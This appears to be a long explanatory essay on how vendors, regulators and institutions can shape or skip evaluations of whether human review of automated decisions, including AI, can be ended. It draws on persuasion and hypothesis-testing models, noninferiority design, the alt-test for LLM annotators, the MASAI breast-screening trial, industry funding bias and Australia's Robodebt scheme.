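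*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers an intermediate case, in which the interested party sometimes secretly dictates an official report. Suppose the vendor has a 20% chance of dictating the evaluator's report, and always dictates a pass. A pass is still convincing only if at most 3/7 of unsafe systems receive one overall, so the genuine test can pass at most 2/7 of them. If the chance of dictation is above 3/7, no pass will convince the regulator. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) similarly finds that a little uncertainty about the test's reliability leads the sponsor to reveal more than in the standard model, which leaves the reader better off. In both models the sponsor makes the test more informative because the reader is suspicious, so a trusting regulator would not get this protection.

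### Choosing which results to report

Sponsors can also run a sound test many times and report the best results. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a researcher who collects k observations and shows the n most favourable.

Suppose a vendor tries its system in ten offices and reports only the highest score. Scores are normally distributed around the system's true quality, and safe systems score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. The regulator sets a pass mark that only 5% of unsafe systems would reach in one randomly chosen office. If the regulator doesn't know that the vendor reported the best of ten scores, about 40% of unsafe systems will pass.

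If the regulator does know, it can raise the pass mark until only 5% of unsafe systems pass again. About 45% of safe systems then pass, compared with 26% when the regulator sees the score from one random office. The selected score is more informative than the random one because the best of ten normally distributed scores varies less than a single score, so real differences in quality stand out more. With exponentially distributed noise, which has a longer upper tail, the best score varies more than a single score, and selection slightly lowers the share of safe systems that pass, from 13.6% to 13.1%.

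Selection is still a poor substitute for complete reporting. In the normal case, a regulator that saw all ten scores could pass about 94% of safe systems at the same 5% error rate. But Di Tillio and colleagues point out that a sponsor may collect more data if it is allowed to select, so banning selection could leave the regulator with less data. They also find that uncertainty about k, the number of offices that took part, tends to hurt the regulator.

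### Stopping at a convenient moment

A vendor that reports every result can still choose when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a sponsor that pays for research, publishes the findings as they arrive and decides at each moment whether to continue. The sponsor applies for approval as soon as the evidence is just enough to convince the regulator, because further evidence could only hurt its case. It gives up when success is too unlikely to justify the cost of more research.

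If testing costs almost nothing and delay does no harm, the vendor keeps testing until the regulator's belief reaches either 50% or nearly zero. That belief must still average 30%, so 60% of systems gain approval, as in the persuasion model. The vendor gets this result without designing a slanted test or committing to anything in advance. If testing is expensive and the vendor gives up when the belief falls to 10%, the approval rate drops to 50%.

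The regulator can respond by committing to a stricter standard. If testing is free and the regulator approves a system only when it is 90% sure, only a third of systems gain approval, and the regulator decides correctly in about 97 of 100 cases instead of 70. It needs this commitment if the sponsor may apply only once and the answer is final, because a regulator that is 60% sure would then prefer to approve. A regulator that can ask for more research will demand stronger evidence even without a commitment, since the sponsor pays for the research.

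When testing is costly, a strict standard also makes sponsors give up sooner, including some whose products are good. Henry and Ottaviani find that a regulator able to commit itself in advance should therefore require somewhat less evidence than it otherwise would. If research is expensive enough, society as a whole, including the sponsor, can be better off when the sponsor decides when to stop. Their results also hold if the sponsor sees the findings privately and can disclose them verifiably, but only if the regulator knows how long the research lasted. A vendor that starts a pilot quietly and announces it once the results look good would violate that condition.

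### A ceiling on false passes

A regulator may have no idea how many of the systems it might see are unsafe. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, proposes a rule that does without this number. The regulator announces its test in advance, and a sponsor that already knows the quality of its product decides whether to pay for the test. A sponsor with an unsafe system will apply if

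**false-pass rate × benefit of approval > cost of the test**

To deter vendors of unsafe systems from applying, a test's false-pass rate should not exceed the cost of the test divided by the benefit of passing. If the test costs the vendor $2 million and ending review would save it $100 million, the ceiling is 2%. At a false-pass rate of 5%, the vendor of an unsafe system gains $3 million on average by applying. At 1%, it loses $1 million on average, and at 3/7, it gains about $41 million.

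Tetenov defends the rule by arguing that good ideas are scarce, while anyone can produce an almost unlimited number of bad ones. Making bad applications unprofitable protects the regulator no matter how many could be submitted.

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, show that whether a company profits from testing an ineffective drug depends on how much approval is worth. In their example, a drug trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial. If companies then test every drug, and there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be ineffective.

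They also apply the rule to simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming that trials cost $50 million and approval brings a profit of $10 billion. If approval requires success in two trials, a company that tests a placebo loses an average of $44 million. If one success out of two is enough, it gains an average of $444 million. The rule can also favour looser tests. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov puts the ceiling for an average late-stage drug trial at around 15%, above the customary 5%.

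Assessments of human review may often need a low ceiling, because running software on stored cases can be cheap. If the $2 million test cost $50,000 instead, the ceiling would fall to 0.05%. Establishing such a low rate takes many more cases, which raises the cost.

A vendor that can rerun a test at little cost will eventually pass by luck, so the ceiling has to cover the whole series of attempts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the rule to sponsors that stop whenever they like. It uses e-processes, measures of evidence whose average value for an unsafe system is at most 1 no matter when the sponsor stops. A simple example is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results so far are if the system is safe than if it is unsafe. An unsafe system has at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever reaching a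 ratio of 50, so a regulator that requires that ratio keeps to the 2% ceiling however long the vendor continues testing.

The same method allows approval in stages. The regulator could end review of simple cases, worth $20 million to the vendor, when the ratio reaches 20, and end review of all other cases, worth $80 million, when the ratio reaches 80. The vendor of an unsafe system can then expect to gain at most $20 million/20 + $80 million/80 = $2 million from approval, which equals the cost of the test.

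### Unsure sponsors and unknown costs

The 2% ceiling deters only vendors that know their system is unsafe. A vendor that thinks its system is 80% likely to be unsafe will still apply if the test passes most safe systems, because the 20% chance that the system is safe is worth far more than $2 million. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) therefore recommends a false-pass rate strictly below cost divided by profit.

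How far below depends on how many bad approvals the regulator can accept. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, derive an upper limit on the share of approved products that are bad. This limit is slightly less than the false-pass rate times the benefit, divided by the cost. In the example, a false-pass rate of 1% guarantees only that at most about half of approved systems are unsafe. A rate of 0.2% lowers the limit to about 10%.

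The regulator also has to know how much the sponsor pays for the test and how much it gains from approval. If an agency pays the vendor to run the pilot, the vendor's cost may be close to zero, and then no achievable false-pass rate will be low enough to deter it.

The ceiling can be higher when a vendor's reputation is at risk. Suppose an unsafe system has a 50% chance of being exposed after approval, and exposure would cost the vendor $120 million. A false pass is then worth $40 million instead of $100 million, and the ceiling rises from 2% to 5%. But exposure depends on somebody noticing the errors, which is less likely once nobody reviews individual cases. Shi and colleagues note that most companies are averse to risk, which also discourages weak applications. Bates and colleagues add that risk aversion can deter some good products too.

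In the persuasion model, the vendor instead has to know the regulator's starting belief. If the regulator starts at 20% rather than 30%, a pass on the 3/7 test raises its belief only to 37%, so it keeps review. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a sponsor that doesn't know the starting belief, infers what it can from earlier decisions, and then picks the test with the best worst-case result. A vendor this cautious may choose a more informative test than the known-belief model predicts.

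Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether people behave as rationally as the models assume. In Wu and Ye's experiment in *Competition in Persuasion*, single senders chose noisy tests and receivers followed the recommendations, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested sample selection and found that participants playing researchers behaved as predicted, while those judging the results deviated significantly from the predictions. The participants playing researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. Real regulators have more experience than these participants, but they face tests that are much harder to understand.

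### Competing tests

The vendor may not keep its 60% approval rate if an opponent can also run tests. Of the 60 systems that pass the vendor's test, 30 are safe and 30 are unsafe. Suppose a reviewers' association can test them again and publishes a result that clears one safe system. Only 29 of the other 59 are safe, so the regulator's estimate of the chance that each is safe falls from 50% to 49%, and it keeps review for all of them. The vendor then has a reason to test those 59 further. As long as the regulator is unsure about any system, one side or the other can gain from another test, so the process ends only when the regulator knows which systems are safe.

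That conclusion holds only if tests are free and rivals can examine anything they like. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in a theoretical paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, show that the effect of competition is ambiguous in general and depends on which tests each party can run. In practice the vendor often controls the system and its logs, and an association without access to them may only be able to collect complaints.

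Where rivals do have access, competition seems to help. In Wu and Ye's experiment, two senders with opposing interests revealed more in total than one sender. Competition between vendors can have a similar effect. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) proves that sponsors competing for the same customer disclose more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure when there are very many.

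The cost-over-benefit ceiling still holds when a rival can also sponsor a test, provided that the regulator still requires a pass on the vendor's own test, because the rival's test then can't improve an unsafe system's chances of approval. The ceiling also applies to the rival's test. If an association would pay $200,000 for a test that might save reviewing work worth $1.5 million to its members, the test should wrongly fail no more than about 13% of safe systems. Otherwise the association would profit from sponsoring the test even when it knew that the system was safe.

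## Study design choices that decide the result

The formal models treat a test as a single choice, but a real evaluation protocol involves many. It sets what the unreviewed system is compared with, which cases count, which outcome matters, how much loss is tolerable and how long to wait for results. A sponsor can find a respectable reason for almost any of these choices. Each can favour removing reviewers or keeping them, and a reader who sees only the headline figure can't tell which.

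### The comparator

The comparator is the arrangement a study compares the automated system with. In the running example, the system gets 2% of cases wrong. If overloaded reviewers stop 10% of those errors, ending review raises the share of wrong outcomes from 1.8% to 2%. If the same people have half as many files and stop 40%, ending review raises it from 1.2% to 2%, an increase four times as large. A vendor will want the study to use the overloaded reviewers, and a reviewers' association will want it to use the ones with fewer files. Both comparisons are legitimate. The first shows what the employer would lose by ending review as it is now, and the second shows what review could achieve if the employer spent more on it.

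Research on breast screening shows how easily readers can confuse such comparisons. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, while others use one. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews three prospective trials in which AI took part in the reading. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, reading with AI detected 29% more cancers than two radiologists did. In AI-STREAM, a Korean trial, it detected 13.8% more than a single radiologist did. The review averages the three trials' results but advises against using the average, because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

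*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service, mainly compared the AI with the first of the two human readers. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers and the first reader 43.7%. Comparisons with the second reader and with the readers' consensus were secondary, although patients receive the decision produced by the whole process. The study also simulated replacing the second reader with AI, which cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%.

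### The cases

Reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others, so their overall catch rate depends on the mix of errors in the study. Suppose they catch 80% of errors where the output contradicts the file and 5% of errors where the file itself is misleading. If half of the errors are contradictions and the rest come from misleading files, the catch rate is 42.5%. If only a tenth are contradictions, it is 12.5%, which is below the 15% that reviewers need to break even. A study can produce either figure without anyone misreporting anything. Evaluators who plant errors, as some AI developers do in studies of coding sessions, choose the mix themselves.

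How a study collects its cases can also change how AI compares with people. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI clearly beat radiologists in reader studies, in which radiologists read a chosen set of images for research. AI scored 0.87 and radiologists 0.81 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of cancers from healthy cases and 0.5 means guessing. When researchers used the original readings of every woman in a screening programme, AI and radiologists performed about equally well. Reader studies usually contain far more cancers than a normal day's work, and the radiologists know that no patient depends on their answers.

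Easy cases can also make a weak system look good. Calderon, Reichart and Dror had language models rate the factual consistency of summaries, where human experts had given the top score 89% of the time. Only Mistral passed their replacement test, which is described below. It passed because its scores were similarly skewed, but across the whole dataset they barely correlated with the experts' scores. Similarly, if 98% of an office's outputs are correct, a checker who approves everything will be right 98% of the time.

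Even an unselected sample of old cases may not match the cases a system processes after launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when 12 NHS sites ran Google's system on live cases without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that the system needed a new threshold for flagging a mammogram.

### The endpoint

A study's endpoint is the measured outcome on which its conclusion is based. In a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, radiologists did not read the roughly two-thirds of mammograms that AI classed as low-risk. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection rose by 15% and the share of women recalled for further tests by nearly 15%. Someone who wants to reduce human reading can therefore report a success by choosing detection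 as the endpoint, while someone who wants to keep it can report a failure by choosing recalls.

Many studies of human review use agreement with the reviewers as the endpoint because the evaluator then doesn't have to find out who was right. This can make review look more or less necessary than it is. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 98% of the time, while reviewers are right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's. The two will disagree in 11.6% of cases. A study that counts every disagreement as a system error will report almost six times the true error rate, and the reviewers will look indispensable. Now suppose the developer trained the system on the reviewers' past decisions and it copies all their mistakes. Agreement is then 100% and review looks pointless, even though 10% of the decisions are wrong.

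Some evidence suggests that agreement can be a decent stand-in for accuracy. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether a language model can replace one of several human annotators, the people who label data for research. The test uses only agreement, which they call a proxy. They checked it on a set of photographs with known correct labels, where the average annotator was right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. But people rarely share a mistaken belief about what is in a photograph. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that errors common to humans and models limit any test that relies on human labels, though their own test held up when they simulated such errors. For prescriptions or benefit claims, an evaluator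 would need outcomes, or experts who investigate a sample of cases without knowing what the system or the reviewer decided.

### The margin

A sponsor who wants to end review usually has to show only that results don't get worse by more than a set margin, not that they improve. A noninferiority study tests this. In medical trials, the margin is the difference that counts as clinically important, according to YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy. An equivalence trial aims to rule out a difference of that size in either direction. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) presents the noninferiority design to drug companies mainly as an option when they can't run a trial that shows superiority.

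The evaluator estimates how much higher the error rate is without review and puts a confidence interval around the estimate. The system passes if the whole interval lies below the margin. This is stricter than finding "no significant difference", which any study can achieve by being small. The number of cases that each arm of the study needs, with and without review, is approximately

**n = (zα + zβ)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²**

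Here p is the error rate, assumed to be the same in both arms, and δ is the margin. zα depends on the risk of wrongly passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and zβ depends on the power, which is the chance of passing a system that is no worse at all. For a 2.5% risk and 90% power, they are 1.96 and 1.28, so (zα + zβ)² is about 10.5. With an error rate of 5%, a margin of 2 percentage points requires about 2,500 cases per arm, and a margin of 0.5 points requires about 40,000. Cutting the margin to a quarter multiplies the number of cases by sixteen, so a sponsor with a limited budget has a legitimate reason to prefer a wide margin.

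In the running example, ending review saves $15 a case and each additional error costs $5,000, so the largest increase in the error rate worth accepting is 15/5,000, or 0.3 percentage points. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors, so that 1.2% of outcomes are wrong with review and 2% without it. Ending review would then add $40 a case in errors to save $15. The system without review would still have about a 92% chance of being judged "not worse" in a study with 2,500 cases per arm and a 2-point margin. With a 0.3-point margin, it would almost certainly fail, but a study would then need about 28,000 cases per arm to reliably pass a change that adds no errors.

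People who want to keep review can also abuse the margin by setting it too small. At a 5% error rate, a margin of 0.05 percentage points requires about four million cases per arm, so an association that insists on it effectively prevents the study.

An ordinary-looking margin can be loose. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's NHS study, used a margin of 5 percentage points both for finding cancers and for clearing healthy women. The first reader wrongly flagged about 48 of every 1,000 women without cancer, and the AI about 57. The margin would have allowed the AI to flag almost 100, about twice the first reader's rate.

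In a trial designed to show an improvement, carelessness such as losing records or missing outcomes tends to hide the improvement, so the sponsor has a reason to prevent it. In a noninferiority study, the same carelessness tends to hide harm. If the evaluator notices only half of the errors in each arm, the true difference of 0.8 points is measured as 0.4, which is below a margin of 0.5.

### Harms too rare to count

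Comparing average error rates gives little information about disasters, because most studies will contain none. The usual tool here is the rule of three: if n independent cases include no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, when the serious-error rate is r, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n.

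A perfect record over the 250 patients planned for the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot would therefore be consistent with a serious error rate of up to 1.2%. If a serious error costs $500,000, the expected loss could be as high as $6,000 a case. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, an evaluator needs 30,000 cases without a serious error. The rule also assumes that somebody would have recognised every serious error. If reviewers would have noticed only half of them, the limit after 250 cases doubles to 2.4%.

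This uncertainty applies to people as well as software, and it is not evidence of danger, although defenders of review sometimes treat it that way. An association that demands 30,000 clean cases from the software should be able to report how many clean cases its own members have.

### When to stop and whom to count separately

Some errors surface late. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit may appeal months later, and a missed tumour can take years to cause symptoms. A study that closes before then misses these errors in both arms, which shrinks the difference between the arms and helps the sponsor of a noninferiority study. A short study can also favour the reviewers, who are fresh and know that someone is watching, while the software still has its early faults.

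Averages can conceal harm to a minority. Suppose 90% of cases are routine and have a 1% error rate with or without review. The other 10% are complicated, and ending review raises their error rate from 3% to 9%. The overall rate rises only from 1.2% to 1.8%, so a large study that allows an increase of up to 1 point would find ending review acceptable. The organisation may have hired reviewers for the people with those complicated cases.

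Calderon and colleagues found this pattern in a dataset of skin lesion images. Google's Gemini-Pro could replace human annotators on the dataset as a whole. But when the researchers looked at the five annotated features separately, every model they tried passed on colour and struggled with shape features, such as irregular borders, which matter in judging whether a lesion is a melanoma.

Subgroup tests are equally useful to someone looking for a reason to keep human review. Suppose the system is no worse for anyone, and an evaluator tests 20 unrelated subgroups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A subgroup result is therefore much more convincing if the evaluator named the group before seeing the data.

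### A test with the saving built in

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, includes the financial advantage of replacing people in its statistical calculation. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of human annotators. Labelling data and reviewing another system's output are different tasks, but in both cases the decision is whether to let a cheaper machine take over a judgement that people now make.

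One test of whether a model can replace human annotators has at least three people label the same items, typically 50 to 100 of them. It compares the model with each annotator in turn, based on how well each matches the remaining annotators. The annotator's score is the share of items on which they match the others at least as well as the model does. The model's score is the share on which it matches the others at least as well as the annotator does, so ties count for both. The model beats that annotator if its score is significantly higher than the annotator's score minus ε, a number that represents the cost and effort of using people. If the model beats at least half of the annotators, it may replace them.

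Suppose three people label 100 items, and each compares with the model in the same way. The person does better on 18 items, the model does better on 10, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so the person scores 90% and the model scores 82%. The gap of 0.08 has a standard error of 0.053, so the test statistic is (0.08 − ε)/0.053. Calderon and colleagues suggest a value of ε for each of three kinds of annotator, which lead to the following verdicts.

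| Description of the annotators | ε | Test statistic | p-value | May the model replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.20 | −2.28 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Skilled workers | 0.15 | −1.33 | 0.09 | No |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | −0.38 | 0.35 | No |

The labels are identical in all three rows. The verdict changes when the allowance ε passes about 0.18 (adjusting for the three comparisons), so a researcher can reverse it by calling the annotators experts. The rationale for the larger allowance is that experts cost more and are harder to find, and that experts who agree closely with each other are harder to beat. But in a hospital or a benefits office, experts are often the ones who catch the expensive mistakes. The value 0.2 is a rule of thumb, whereas the 0.3-point margin in the running example follows from the costs of a check and an error.

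The problem also appears in real data. When Calderon and colleagues varied ε on their ten datasets, nearly every model failed below 0.05 and nearly every model passed above 0.3. They say that any value can be valid if the researcher justifies it, for example by the consequences of mistakes, and ask researchers to publish their reasons. They also warn that someone could misuse the test by recruiting weak annotators for the model to beat, so they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with each other.

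*AltRA-Test*, by several of the same researchers, replaces the fixed allowance with one that depends on how much the humans disagree. By default, swapping a model for one of three annotators may increase disagreement by at most 10%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model's margin is 0.01 when the annotators reach 0.9 and 0.07 when they reach 0.3. Omar and colleagues chose the 10% from simulations in which they knew the right answers, so that models worse than the humans would pass less than 5% of the time. These simulations are a better basis for the allowance than the annotators' job title, but the margin still widens as the annotators agree less. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend not using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

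Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompting method, and in 95 with the best of up to five methods for each model. Omar and colleagues report both figures, but a vendor that tried five prompts and published only the best result would be selecting its sample much as Di Tillio and colleagues model.

### Breast screening with fewer readers

MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, avoids several of these weaknesses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists without AI or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the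 radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is hard to skew because it does not depend on whether radiologists agree with the software, and finding more harmless tumours doesn't improve it. However, measuring it required two years of follow-up. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, after the first 80,033 women the researchers could report only that screening had detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

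The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women (82 cases), and the control group had 1.76 (93 cases). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial passed because its margin was 20% and the interval's upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

The test was demanding despite this seemingly generous margin, because so few women develop interval cancers. By a standard approximation, the AI group needed about 11% fewer interval cancers than the control group to pass, and it had 12% fewer. Two or three more cases in the AI group would have made the trial fail. If the two arrangements had been exactly equal, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of passing.

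Press coverage overstated the trial's result. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is headlined "Fewer missed cancer cases", yet the confidence interval includes an 18% increase in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant. The trial showed that interval cancers are unlikely to rise by more than a fifth, but not that they fall.

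The difference in sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds, looks more impressive, at 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Sensitivity depends on both the number of cancers found and the number missed, and most of the gain comes from finding more. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have surfaced later, or perhaps never. The expert panel thinks finding them is a benefit, since most were small, invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening clears, was 98.5% in both groups.

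Lund University reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% in a mammography trial. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports reducing human review but not removing it. The trial compared fewer readings with AI support against more readings without it. In the AI group, a second radiologist read only the mammograms with the highest risk scores, so the trial can't show what a second reader with the software would have added on the rest. A hospital that already has the software needs to know that when deciding whether to keep the second reader.

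Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona who was not involved in the trial, lists other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial covered one country, one AI system and radiologists with moderate to high experience. It collected no data on race or ethnicity, so nobody can check the results for those subgroups.

MASAI's funding came from the Swedish Cancer Society, the Swedish government and a confederation of regional cancer centres, but public money does not rule out links with industry. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar scoring system, and its affiliations include ScreenPoint Medical, a company that makes such software. Kristina Lång later led MASAI. Working with a manufacturer is normal in this field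 and is no sign that anyone biased the trial. The trial's endpoint and registered protocol would have made that difficult.

### What funding does to results

No single trial can show whether its funder influenced it, but researchers have compared many medical trials by who paid for them. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues took a random half of the randomised trials listed in the PubMed database for 2011 (*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, 2015). They kept the 319 that compared treatments directly and had at least 100 participants. They counted a result as favourable if the new treatment was better in a superiority trial, or close enough in a noninferiority or equivalence trial.

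More than 80% of industry-funded trials had favourable results, compared with 59% of those with only nonprofit funding. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times as high with industry funding and 3.2 times as high with a noninferiority or equivalence design. Of the 57 trials with both industry funding and one of these designs, 55 had favourable results. Only three trials in the sample had two companies as joint sponsors, each with its own product in the comparison.

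Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied with data on 175 noninferiority comparisons published between 1993 and 2009. They found that 83% favoured the new treatment and that the funding source made no important difference. They call noninferiority a very "safe" design for industry and for others with a stake in the result. Of the 28 noninferiority and equivalence trials without industry funding that Flacco and colleagues had counted, 20 succeeded. The two datasets differ on whether the funder matters, but most trials succeeded in both, which suggests that a public agency hoping to save money would also benefit from a noninferiority study.

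The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers that compared studies by funder. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. Yet on standard checklists for bias, they did as well as the others on randomisation and follow-up, and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calls the findings "definitive evidence" of bias. The review itself is more cautious, rating the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

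Companies can get many favourable results without any distortion if they select promising products carefully. Flacco and colleagues offer four explanations for favourable results: companies may run better trials, pay for large trials only after early ones have gone well, choose weak comparators and endpoints, or leave failures unpublished. They say it is impossible to tell how much each contributes.

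None of these studies examined assessments of human review, and they contain little evidence even on medical devices, the closest comparison to a diagnostic AI system. The sample that Flacco and colleagues analysed contained no device trials. Cochrane found no difference between drugs and devices in how sponsorship relates to conclusions, but only four papers addressed the question. The size of the effect therefore cannot be applied to human review, and an agency would have no basis for expecting vendors' pilots to favour the vendor exactly 1.27 times as often as independent ones.

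The mechanisms probably carry over, because whoever pays for a pilot can choose the comparator, the endpoint and the margin, as a drug company can. Some safeguards are weaker than in drug trials. In 2011, 86% of the industry-funded drug trials in the sample were on a public register, so outsiders could at least look for changes to the plan, and drug regulators examine the design of trials that support an application. Many organisations that test whether they can stop human review have neither a register nor a regulator. Testing software on stored cases is also cheap enough to run privately first, and a vendor can update the system the week after it passes. Evaluators do have one advantage, because software can process a case that people have already decided, whereas a drug trial cannot give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. Each case can then serve as its own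 comparison, which often reduces the number of cases a study needs.

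## Removing human review without a test

Design choices like these matter only if someone completes a study. An institution that wants to end human review can avoid an unwelcome finding by never commissioning an assessment, by leaving one unfinished, or by classifying its system so that the rules don't require one. Nobody then has to distort a result, and critics have no study to challenge.

The office in the earlier example handles 100,000 cases a year and spends $1.5 million on review. Suppose there is a 40% chance that its reviewers catch 40% of errors, which prevents $4 million of losses a year, and a 60% chance that they catch only 10%, which prevents $1 million. If the office ends review without a test, it is certain to save $1.5 million a year. If it tests first and acts on the result, there is a 40% chance that it has to keep the reviewers, so its expected saving falls by $600,000.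 For the office and its claimants together, testing first is worth about $1 million a year more than ending review untested, because it avoids a 40% chance of losing $4 million to save $1.5 million. But an office that bears little of the loss from errors is still better off without the test.

Cost is a poor reason to skip the test when a system is very inaccurate. Proving that errors are rare can take thousands of cases, but if a quarter of decisions are wrong, a check of 20 random cases will find at least one mistake more than 99% of the time. Two government systems that took over work from people, one in Australia and one in Michigan, appear to have had error rates of at least 25%.

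### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt programme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A royal commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes later investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints her overview of what happened.

Before Robodebt, the department compared the income that people on benefits had declared with tax records. Each year it gave compliance officers about 20,000 files that showed the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer asked the employer for details of each payment. The department demanded money back only after these checks.

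Robodebt replaced most of this work with software. The department wrote to recipients and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had reported, which was often the whole year. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

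By law, however, benefits depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would correctly have declared no income while unemployed. Averaged over the year, those earnings come to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would seem to have had undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

The government expected a budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The department planned 866,857 reviews in the first round. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officers could manage fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year, and the savings were impossible without automatic averaging. An assessment that recommended restoring the officers' checks would therefore have ended the scheme in its planned form.

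The forecast was also weak because officials assumed that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies from past years concealed debts. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising files from each of those years, and Holmes thought these had probably yielded most of the money.

The department ran trials in 2015 in which staff applied the new method by hand. Only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most of the planned reviews, more than 500,000 in all. Nobody properly evaluated the trials. In September 2016 the department moved from a limited release with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. It had put off testing the online screens with users until 2017. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404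 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

### Legal advice that stayed in draft

Officials also avoided a clear answer on whether averaging was legal. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that it might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

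In January 2017, after many press reports about false debts, lawyers at Human Services drafted a request for outside advice. The department's chief counsel then recommended a legal review of the whole process if the department wanted assurance. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary responsible for the scheme, had written that she was unsure whether to "scare the horses" in this way. She decided against it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Social Services did not have the opinion finalised or act on it.

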